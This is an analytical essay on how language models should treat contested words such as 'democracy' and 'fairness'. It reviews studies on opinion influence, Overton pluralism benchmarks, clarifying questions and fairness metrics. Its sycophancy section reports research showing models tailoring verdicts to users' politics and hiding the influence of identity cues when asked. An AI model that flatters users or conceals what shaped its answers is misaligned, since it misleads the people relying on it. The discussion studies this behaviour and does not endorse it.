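Silent choices matter more if users adopt the model's view. The experiment closest to an ordinary default is in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's text and others read a summary by GPT-4o. Everyone then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

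Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, where higher scores are more liberal. The difference is small: if opinions are roughly normally distributed, a random reader of the GPT-4o summaries would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time. The average was 3.67 when the researchers deliberately gave GPT-4o a liberal slant and 3.36 when they gave it a conservative one. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are "modest but could compound" for people who often use chatbots to look up facts.

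The result for the default summaries is a little fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. Wikipedia also has its own framing, so we can't tell from the comparison which source was slanted.

Writing assistants have produced similar shifts. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same with biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people, according to the abstract in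 beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

Influence isn't always harmful, though. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with a model, and about 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. On average, their opinions moved much as opinions do in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with each other and with experts. Hardly anyone thinks those citizens have been manipulated. If people change their minds after seeing the considerations on several sides, that favours flagging.

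None of these experiments varied only the conception of a contested word. In a better test, one group would read that Singapore is a democracy because it holds elections, and another would read that it isn't because one party always wins them. A week later, both groups would classify invented countries as democracies or not. If their classifications differed in the direction of the answers they had read, they would have absorbed a conception of democracy and not just an opinion about Singapore.

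We also don't know how well a caveat would protect people, because the evidence about warnings is mixed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the writing assistant's bias didn't prevent the shift. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with a general warning given before people talked with a model that was trying to persuade them. The results may differ because people can treat a chatbot as an opponent in an argument, whereas an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of their own sentence.

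Warnings can also make people too skeptical. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who heard that ChatGPT was biased against their party became harder to persuade, even though it was trying to correct their misconceptions. Such a warning makes people discount the whole answer. A flag on a contested word can be much more precise, because it marks only the step that depends on a conception, not the facts.

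The wording probably matters too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) described the same error rate in two ways to people doing medical tasks. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the message stressed the risk of error than when it stressed the system's accuracy.

### Three answers about Singapore

A flag can be half a sentence long or take up most of the answer. "Is Singapore a democracy?" is a useful example because the basic facts are fairly clear and the conceptions disagree about what they add up to. The shortest version gives a verdict and mentions the condition it depends on:

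> Singapore is only partly a democracy, if democracy means a fair contest for power and not just an honest vote count. It holds regular elections, but one party has governed since 1959, and the law restricts protest and the press.

A middle version gives the two most likely readings and a verdict for each:

> It depends mostly on whether you define democracy by voting or by competition. Singaporeans vote regularly, the count is honest and opposition parties hold seats in parliament, so the country is a democracy by a minimal definition. Many political scientists also require that the opposition has a fair chance of replacing the government. Singapore doesn't meet that definition, because restrictions on protest, the press and political speech help the party that has governed since 1959.

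The longest is a full map, which here follows V-Dem's five conceptions:

> Singapore does better by some standards of democracy than by others. Its elections are regular and honestly counted, but limits on speech and protest make the governing party hard to defeat. As a check on power, courts enforce ordinary law reliably, but the government can detain people without trial on security grounds. The public can participate through frequent government consultations, though most protests need a permit. In public debate, ministers explain their policies at length but can also order corrections to online statements they consider false. Compulsory voting and a requirement that parties field a minority candidate in some constituencies make access to power more equal, but one party controls the route to high office. Singapore is therefore not fully democratic if you require a fair contest between parties,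 but it is a democracy if regular and honest elections are enough.

The shortest answer is probably the best default for someone who is just curious. It adds about fifteen words, and a reader who disagrees with the condition can see exactly what to dispute. "People disagree about what democracy means" is even shorter but doesn't tell the reader how the answer would change. The shortest answer favours one conception by giving its verdict first, so a developer who wants to avoid that might prefer the middle answer. The map suits a student writing an essay.

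A model can organise rival conceptions of fairness by question instead of by theory. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka compare their six conceptions of justice by asking on what basis people are owed something, who is owed it, and what they are owed. For the freelancers, the questions are whether the split should follow hours or need, whether it should include a friend who helped for an afternoon, and whether it should cover credit with the client as well as money. Most of the disagreement is about the first question, so a short answer could mention only that one.

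A developer can also let users choose the length of the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest controls for switching between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". This keeps the first answer short, but users who don't ask for alternatives still aren't told that the model chose one conception over others.

### Overton pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) sets a more demanding standard called *Overton pluralism*, which a model meets if its response includes every reasonable answer to the question. An answer is *reasonable* if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An answer is *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window",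 a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time, which Sorensen and colleagues adapt to mean all the reasonable answers to a question.

Under the second definition, an answer can be reasonable because evidence supports it or just because many people believe it, so a popular mistake could qualify. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add top-down restrictions, such as safety rules. For contested words, popular support will usually be the relevant test, because evidence alone can't show whether democracy requires a fair contest or only an honest count.

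Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, developed a way to measure this idea. They recruited 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population and used 60 questions. Fifteen were political, on subjects such as gun control and free speech, and 45 were about values more generally, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person answered three questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on whether they agreed with other people's statements.

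An algorithm then used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A model covers a group's viewpoint if its members give the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing them. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, there were six viewpoints, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which gives 0.33. About two thirds of people held one of those two, so its weighted score was 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on that question. These are the overall scores, after an adjustment for differences between questions:

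| Model | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Combining the best answers of all eight models would give an unweighted score of only 0.69. A model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that large groups are hard to satisfy because people with the same view can disagree about whether an answer represents it.

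They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings of newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. These are rough estimates, because the same method had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

The low scores are less bad than they look, because some of the "viewpoints" seem to belong to one person each. About 60 people answered each question. On one about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only about 7 percent of respondents, or roughly four people, held them. Four people with unusual voting patterns don't represent four significant parts of the population. The weighted score handles this better and is probably the one developers should track.

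A viewpoint in this benchmark also differs from a conception. Two people who both think free speech means the absence of government interference can land in different groups because they disagree about a particular law. A model could cover both viewpoints while relying on one conception throughout. Wright and colleagues' count of distinct claims has the same problem. The method would work for conceptions if researchers asked people what they require of a democracy instead of what policies they support.

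A model can also get full coverage by listing everything. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should check validity as well as coverage, that is, whether people hold or would defend the views a model lists. A full map of conceptions needs this check. When Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka applied their own map to a system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, the capitalist version put a price on liberty. That is a fair extension of the theory, and it resembles bail, but few people who defend free markets would recognise it as their view of justice.

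### Objections to flagging

Flagging rival conceptions could make answers long and evasive. Ordinary training already pushes models in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that raw models tend to give different answers on different attempts, while trained assistants put several of them into one longer response. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the benchmark doesn't penalise this, since adding another perspective always helps the score.

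Their own study suggests that balance needn't take many words. They took questions on 20 divisive US issues from Reddit and had 7,434 Americans rate models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The balanced answers, written by GPT-5.4, had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| Type of answer (all by GPT-5.4) | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
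|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Each side's approval fell by only about 0.06 when the answer was balanced instead of agreeing with them, and their fairness ratings hardly changed. This should somewhat reassure a developer who worries that raters always prefer confident answers. However, people were rating answers to questions that someone else had asked, and a person who needs to send an invoice tonight may be less patient with a balanced answer.

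A more serious worry is false balance, where an answer makes a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly drawn window would cause this. Some participants in the approval study thought the answers they read had this problem. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the answer was balanced, which Stray and colleagues think happened because conservatives disapproved of including the other side at all.

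Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models were bad at this in 2024. For Singapore, "Most political scientists also require a fair contest" would tell the reader more than a bare list of views. But support isn't the same as merit, and a model that ranks conceptions only by popularity is again choosing by common usage.

A developer can avoid a lot of false balance by having the model name rival conceptions only when they disagree about the case at hand. North Korea fails all five of V-Dem's conceptions, so a model can say that it isn't a democracy without listing them. Likewise, a model can say that a bribed judge is unfair without explaining rival conceptions of fairness. Facts don't need balancing either, so a model should tell everyone that one party has governed Singapore since 1959, whatever they think democracy requires.

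Somebody still has to decide which conceptions are reasonable. The criterion "significant swaths of the population" gives different answers for different populations. The benchmark used only Americans, so its range of conceptions is American. A survey in China might add the conception that a government is democratic if it consults widely and gets good results. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the range vary between groups, but then a model might show users in Beijing and Boston different sets of conceptions, and neither user would see what had been left out.

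I don't think any procedure removes this judgment, but a developer can make it easier to criticise by publishing the list of conceptions its model names. The list could include a conception if its supporters apply it consistently, even when they dislike the result. The Chinese conception would qualify if its supporters were willing to call a multiparty government democratic whenever it consulted widely and governed well. This standard is also contestable, but applying it doesn't require agreeing with the conception.

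Naming the rival conceptions can also start an unnecessary argument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that vague words help people work together. The slogan "we are the 99%" united people angry about debt, housing and wages, partly because it didn't say which mattered most. They raise this as an objection to models that fix a meaning, but it also applies to models that list the meanings. Three freelancers who all want to "just be fair" might be happy with a split by hours until an assistant tells them about three other conceptions of fairness.

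Some users just want an answer. The short version about Singapore gives them one, and they can ignore the condition. Making them answer a clarifying question or read a list first would be worse. If a user asks for one word, the model can give one word. Its choice of conception is then hardly silent, because the user has turned down the explanation.

### A threshold for speaking up

These objections suggest that a model should flag some contested words and not others. One way to decide is to compare what the caveat costs with what it might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the user means something other than the conception the model would use, *L* the cost of a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of the caveat. The model should flag when

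$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong reading causes a loss of 5 and a caveat causes a loss of 1. Nobody has measured these values. If there is a 10 percent chance that the user means something else, the expected loss from omitting the caveat is 0.5, so the model should omit it. At 40 percent, the expected loss is 2, so the model should add the caveat. The break-even point is 20 percent.

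Whether to add a caveat depends on how much harm a wrong reading would do as well as how likely it is. If the question is for a pub quiz and the harm would be 1, even a 40 percent chance of a wrong reading doesn't justify a caveat. If a charity is deciding which countries to fund and the harm would be 50, a 5 percent chance does. The rule also assumes that the caveat works. If half of users skip it, the expected benefit with a 40 percent chance and a harm of 5 falls from 2 to 1, which only just offsets the caveat's downside of 1.

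A developer could estimate *p* from surveys of what people mean by a word, or from the model's own behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a post and sends the post to a human if the verdicts differ. An assistant could similarly answer a question under several wordings and add a flag when the answers disagree. But a model that applies the electoral conception under every wording would never trigger the flag, so this check would miss the unstated choices that the model makes most consistently.

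The rule also considers only harm to the person asking. A user may lose nothing from an answer that treats fairness as payment by hours. But if millions of people get the same answer, it may harm those who later have to argue for another conception, and nobody could see that harm in a single conversation.

The rule fails more basically for users who have no conception in mind. A teenager who has just learned the word "democracy" and asks whether Singapore is one doesn't mean anything different from the model. So *p* is zero, and under the rule the model would not mention rival conceptions, even though its answer is most likely to shape this user's idea of democracy. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gives some support to this worry. In its experiment, chatbots argued from a set of values without telling people so, and people with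 less rigid political commitments seemed easier to sway than those with strong views, who tended to resist.

If a developer redefined *p* as the chance that the teenager would prefer a different conception after hearing the alternatives, *p* would depend on which alternatives the model names and how well it explains them. The developer couldn't know *p* without first deciding what the flag would say.

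## Taking the conception from the user

In user-led framing, the model takes its conception from the user and uses its own default only when it has to. The appeal is that the model doesn't have to estimate what a user means by "fair" if the user has told it. But users rarely define their terms, so the model often has to infer their conception from weaker evidence, and it can get this wrong.

Suppose a parent describes how a local school chooses its pupils and asks, "Is this school admissions policy fair?" The school gives its places to the children with the highest marks in an entrance test. Any child can sit the test, but many richer families pay for months of tutoring first. Under formal equality, the policy is fair because the same rule applies to every child. Under equal opportunity, it probably isn't, because children whose parents can't afford a tutor have a much smaller chance of getting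 a place.

### The case for following the user

One argument is about autonomy. OpenAI says it has its models follow instructions, even ones that some people disagree with, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If its models obeyed only instructions that fitted its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Choosing one conception of fairness for every parent who asks about a school would do the same on a smaller scale.

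The other argument for taking the conception from the user is that it answers the question they asked. A parent who wonders whether poorer children have a real chance learns nothing from hearing that the same rule applies to everyone, and doesn't need an introduction to political philosophy. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the October 2026 Model Spec warns models against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

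Both arguments are strong when the user has chosen a conception, but much weaker when the model has only guessed which one the user would choose.

### Four ways to learn what the parent means

The parent might say, "By fair I mean that the same rule applies to every child." Philosophers call this a *stipulated definition*, one that a speaker sets for the purpose of a discussion. The model has very good reason to use it, because the parent chose it and can see what the answer depends on. But Cookson and colleagues found that the word "fairness" leads models to mix in their own ideas, so the model should probably first determine whether the same rule applies to every child, and only then give a verdict on fairness.

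The model might instead ask whether the parent wants to know if the school treats all applicants alike or if poorer children have a real chance. This is nearly as good, but because the model chose the options, a parent who thinks places should go to the children who most need a good school may just pick whichever sounds closer.

Sometimes the conversation implies a conception. If the parent has complained about the price of tutoring and mentioned that nobody from the nearby housing estate got in last year, equal opportunity is the natural reading. But the user could also be a school governor who disagrees with these complaints and is preparing for criticism. The model can act on the natural reading if it states the assumption: "If your worry is that poorer children don't get a real chance, the policy looks unfair."

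Finally, the model might infer the conception from memory or from who the parent seems to be. It may have a record of them once asking for help with an essay against quotas, or it may guess their politics from a name, postcode or turn of phrase.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026), a paper on predicting judgments that depend on people's values, gives a similar list of what a system can use: people's explanations in their own words, values they select from a list, or sociocultural descriptors, the last only when "appropriate and ethically permissible". Accuracy is only one reason for this caution. A model with a good memory may well predict the parent's conception better from it than from their answer to a badly worded question. But the parent can't correct an assumption they can't see, so a silent inference gives the model less licence to adopt a conception, even when the inference is right.

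### How often models ask

Models have usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but when asked to answer, they typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions. Supplying background passages made all the models less likely to ask.

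Su and Cardie conclude that the models can detect more ambiguity than their answers reveal, and they blame training that rewards whatever raters find helpful. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill was only a tendency to say "ambiguous". A prompt that requests an answer may also make clarifying questions less likely. The models are old, too (the newest was GPT-4.1).

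Somewhat newer models ask more often during long tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 work sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which definition of the first quarter to use, while Claude's were broader. But 72 percent of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task, which is late to ask about a contested word. A model that has ranked half of a school's applicants by test marks before asking what "fair" means may have to start again.

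### How developers can train models to ask

Researchers mostly use simulated users, each with a hidden intention, to train models to ask clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that such questions are still rare in practice. Its method scores each possible question by how accurate the final answer is after the user replies, then trains the model to favour the questions that led to more accurate answers. *SpeakRL* (2025) instead uses a second model to grade the questions, and provides 25,000 synthetic conversations for training.

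*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a precise measure of what a question is worth:

$$r = \ln \frac{p(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the user's reply})}{p(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})}$$

Here *y\** is the right answer, and the probabilities come from a separate model that stays fixed during training. Suppose the simulated parent cares about equal opportunity, so the right answer is "unfair". If their reply raises the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward for the question is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. A question about the colour of the school uniform gets no reward. A model trained only to gather information might ask people too many questions, so *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) caps the reward for any single question and subtracts a penalty for long conversations.

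These methods assume that the user has an intention a question can uncover, but many questions miss it. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), when the model asked a single question, the simulated user gave no usable answer about two thirds of the time, because the hidden intention didn't cover what the model had asked. Questions about location failed 75 to 87 percent of the time, yet they made up about half of the questions Gemini asked.

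Unlike the simulated user, a real parent who has never thought about what fairness requires can form a view on the spot. But then asking the question has helped to create the conception it was meant to discover, so the question's wording matters a great deal.

### Whether users like being asked

Asking users about their preferences seems to make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each question offered two options, with a benefit and a drawback for each. This would also be a good format for asking about fairness.

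The people who answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking its answers, requested fewer changes, and accepted more answers unchanged. Some answers contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week. People were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about than if it didn't. Yet 143 of the 180 people said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

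Part of this may be reasonable. The answers did fit these people's preferences better, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. The result is still a warning, because a parent who has just told the model that they care about poorer children's chances may not notice if it then judges the policy by how many poor children apply, when the parent wanted to know how many get in.

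A model can also avoid the extra round of messages by listing the possible interpretations in one reply, with an answer to each. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, rewarding them for covering the valid interpretations of an ambiguous request and discouraging them from inventing alternatives for a clear one. For the parent's question, this is probably better than asking for clarification, since reading two short verdicts takes less time than answering a question. Asking makes more sense before a long piece of work that would take a lot of effort to redo.

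### Adopting a viewpoint faithfully

Once the model knows which conception the user holds, it has to apply it. This requires *steerable pluralism*, the ability to adopt a requested viewpoint faithfully instead of answering from a fixed default. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the viewpoint can be a specific perspective, such as the right to life, or the majority perspective of a demographic group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds personalisation, where a model adopts the values of a particular user.

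For contested words, following a definition the user gives is very different from inferring one. A parent who defines "fair" has asked for a specific perspective. A model that works out the parent's demographic group and adopts its majority view does so without being asked, and like a default based on common usage, it will be wrong about everyone who holds a minority view.

Models vary in how far prompts can steer them. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested this by prompting models to respond as someone who strongly identifies with a particular value. Claude-4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 changed their answers only a little, especially when the prompt steered them away from a value. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and two other models responded more consistently, though the size of the change depended on the value. Models already endorsed some values, such as security, so strongly that prompts could barely increase their endorsement.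 These results may not apply to models released since. A small change also isn't always a failure, because a model that still endorses honesty when prompted not to may be working as intended.

A large change isn't always a success either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes checking steered answers against those of people who actually hold the viewpoint:

$$\Delta = D(P_0, P_H) - D(P_s, P_H)$$

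*P_H* describes how those people answer, *P₀* how the model answers by default, and *P_s* how it answers when told to take their viewpoint. *D* is the distance between two sets of answers, so a positive result means steering brought the model's answers closer to the people's.

Suppose 70 percent of people who define fairness as equal opportunity call the school's policy unfair. The model calls it unfair in 50 percent of its attempts by default, and in 95 percent when told to take their viewpoint. If distance is the difference in percentages, the model is 0.20 from the group by default and 0.25 from it when instructed, so the result is 0.20 − 0.25, or −0.05. The instruction moved the model in the right direction but too far, so its answers exaggerate the group's view. A good test would also reword the instruction to see whether the effect persists, and check that answers to unrelated questions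 stay the same.

A stated definition needs a different test, because the parent may mean something that no group of survey respondents does. Researchers can give the model a definition and several dozen policies, and check whether its verdict on each policy follows from the definition. They should also check that adopting the definition doesn't change the model's account of the facts. For example, a model that adopts formal equality shouldn't start claiming that tutoring has no effect on marks.

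### What the October 2026 Model Spec says about context

The section "Consider context carefully" in OpenAI's new Spec covers how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories, files and search results. Its rules apply well to conceptions that a model has inferred, though they aren't specific to contested words.

KIberblick reports that models have to distinguish what a user said from what they inferred about the user. They shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and a preference inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. So if a parent once asked for an essay that defined fairness as equal opportunity, the model shouldn't assume that the parent always uses that definition. If the parent types a different definition today, it takes priority over anything in memory.

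The model should ask the user or state its assumption when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent that automatically pays invoices checks with the user when the bank details have changed. The Spec also requires models to answer accurately when users ask how context influenced a reply, but only users who already suspect such an influence will ask.

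In another example, from 日本時事新聞, a user who once told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, because placing the order without comment ignores the earlier request and refusing gives it too much weight. It could ask about a remembered conception in the same way: "You've judged school policies by poorer children's chances before. Do you want to use that standard here?"

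In the passage Mowshowitz quotes against privately deciding what someone wants, OpenAI also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". On this view, even a model that could predict the parent's conception perfectly would have a reason to say which conception it was using.

### Telling each parent what they want to hear

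*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25 percent of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

Taking the conception from the user could make sycophancy harder to detect. Suppose two parents ask a model whether a school's admissions policy is fair. The model can judge the policy by formal equality and call it fair for the parent whose daughter got in, then judge it by equal opportunity and call it unfair for the parent whose son narrowly missed a place. Both parents are pleased, and neither answer contains a false statement. A developer could test for this by keeping the parent's stated definition of fairness the same and changing only whether the child got in. If the verdict changed, the model would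 be following the parent's hopes rather than their definition.

Models have also changed their answers to match a user's politics. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues introduced the same questions with short biographies of liberal or conservative users. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that user would prefer, including on whether government should be bigger or smaller. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models matched the user's stated view more than 90 percent of the time. Those models are now very old, but the method would work just as well for contested words. The parent could introduce themselves as a conservative in one conversation and a socialist in another, and ask about the same policy both times.

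Some of these changes may not be faults. Socialists and conservatives hold different conceptions of fairness on average, so a model that considered the parent's politics might more often answer the question the parent meant. But many conservatives care about poor children's chances, and a parent who mentions their politics hasn't asked the model to agree with them.

Identity cues are even weaker evidence. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found that models gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it, and that the models' replies hid this influence when users asked about it. Durmus and colleagues also found stereotypes when they asked a model to answer as people from a given country would. In the school example, a model might assume that a parent with a Nigerian name wants to hear about disadvantage.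 If that parent has paid for two years of tutoring and strongly believes in the test, the model's answer would not address their question.

### When both parents say "equality"

Suppose the two parents meet at a public consultation and both say that admissions should respect equality. One learned from an assistant that equality means identical treatment, and the other that it means equal opportunity. They vote for the same statement of principles, then are surprised to find that they disagree about the entrance test.

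Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn about this harm to shared vocabulary, which they call a breakdown of shared meaning. In one of their examples, models tuned to different ideologies give users in different echo chambers different answers on the same political topics, reinforcing what each group already hears. They point out that shared meaning also breaks down without models. AI researchers use words such as "bias" and "interpretability" in several incompatible senses, which makes it hard to tell whether two papers are about the same thing.

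Nobody seems to have measured how much models add to the problem. The parents may have disagreed about equality long before they used an assistant, and a model that gave both of them the same default would have imposed a conception on at least one of them. User-led framing probably does more to keep people from discovering such differences than to create them. A parent who asks a neighbour whether the policy respects equality may well end up in an argument and learn that the word has another meaning.

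The assistant can easily prevent much of this by naming the conception in its answer. If it writes that the policy "respects equality in the sense that every child sits the same test", the parent can repeat those words at the consultation, and the other parent will know what to object to.

### A democracy with only one party

Some definitions are harder to go along with. A user might write, "By democracy I mean a government that consults its people and gives them what they need. Is a one-party state that does both a democracy?" The Chinese government's white paper defends a conception quite like this. The model could adopt the definition without comment:

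> Yes, it is a democracy.

It could adopt the definition and name it as the user's:

> By your definition, yes, as long as the consultation can change what the government does. Many other definitions also require that voters be able to replace the government, which they can't do in a one-party state.

Or it could decline the definition:

> No. A democracy needs competitive elections.

If the model declines, nobody can quote it as endorsing one-party rule. But its reply doesn't address what the user asked, which is what follows from their definition, and it presents the electoral conception as the only one.

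Adopting the user's definition without comment answers the question, and in a private conversation it may do no harm. But the answer can mislead when someone uses it without the definition. The user might post a screenshot of only the answer, or might shift from their own sense of "democracy" to the ordinary one by arguing that since the country is a democracy, its people must be able to vote the government out.

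Attributing the definition to the user is usually the best of the three options. It answers the question, and the condition on consultation keeps the definition from being too easy to satisfy. The user's authority covers only the meaning of the word. Whether a particular government really consults people is a factual question, and if that government controls the press and the opinion polls, the model should say that the evidence is poor.

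The model should decline the user's definition in two situations. The first is when the definition leaves nothing to judge. If "democracy" means whatever the ruling party says it means, any country would count as one if its rulers said so. The model can point this out and suggest a plainer word, such as "government". The second is when the word will reach readers who can't see the definition. If the user wants a press release headlined "Observers confirm that the country is a democracy", readers will take the word in its ordinary sense, and the user can't agree to a definition on their behalf. The model could offer to write "Government says it consults citizens widely" instead, if that is true.

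## Tasks in which one conception must be chosen

When an AI model answers a question about a one-party state, it can explain whose definition of democracy it is using. Other tasks require an output that can't include this explanation. A recruiter who asks an assistant to rank 200 applicants by how "qualified" they are gets one list. A moderation model has to leave a post up or take it down. A model that grades other models' answers for "helpfulness" has to output a score, and an agent that runs a student hardship fund has to send specific sums to specific people.

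Averaging the conceptions doesn't avoid the choice, because somebody has to set the weights and the mixture is itself a conception of who should get help. Suppose the hardship fund can help one more student. Ana scores 9 out of 10 for need and 4 for academic promise, while Ben scores 5 and 7. If the agent gives need and promise equal weight, Ana wins 6.5 to 6. If promise counts for 60 percent, Ben wins 6.2 to 6.

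The choice of model can also affect the result. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that different models gave the same texts. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. Rival conceptions of integrity may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because the correlation was even lower (0.23) for how specific the texts were, which is hardly a moral question.

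Developers can't always tell which model is right by comparing the models' ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a comment may have more than one correct rating for a concept like "toxicity". If each human rater has to pick a single rating, a grading model can be marked wrong for a rating that the same raters would have accepted as reasonable.

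### Why a lender can't pass every test of fairness

With fairness, the need to choose is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a lender's model flags the loan applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses them. The applicants belong to two groups, and the lender wants the model to work equally well for both. Four numbers describe how it does in each group:

- *p*, the **base rate**, is the share of the group who would default.
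- *PPV*, the positive predictive value or **precision**, is the share of flagged people who would default.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate or **miss rate**, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate or **false-alarm rate**, is the share of people who would have repaid but whom the model flags anyway.

The four are not independent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that

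$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The formula can be proved by counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* would default, and the model flags *pN*(1 − *FNR*) of them. These correct flags make up a share *PPV* of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would have repaid gives the formula.

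Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both groups, with 100 applicants in each. In the first group, 50 people would default. The model correctly flags 40 of them, and since these are 80 percent of its flags, it also wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who would have repaid, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. In the second group, 20 people would default. The model correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who would have repaid, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. An applicant who would have repaid is therefore four times as likely to be refused in the first group as in the second, although the precision and miss rate are the same in both.

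The lender can equalise the false alarms, but then something else becomes unequal. Each cell gives the first group and then the second:

| What the lender equalises | Precision | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and misses | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
| Misses and false alarms | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Precision and false alarms | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |

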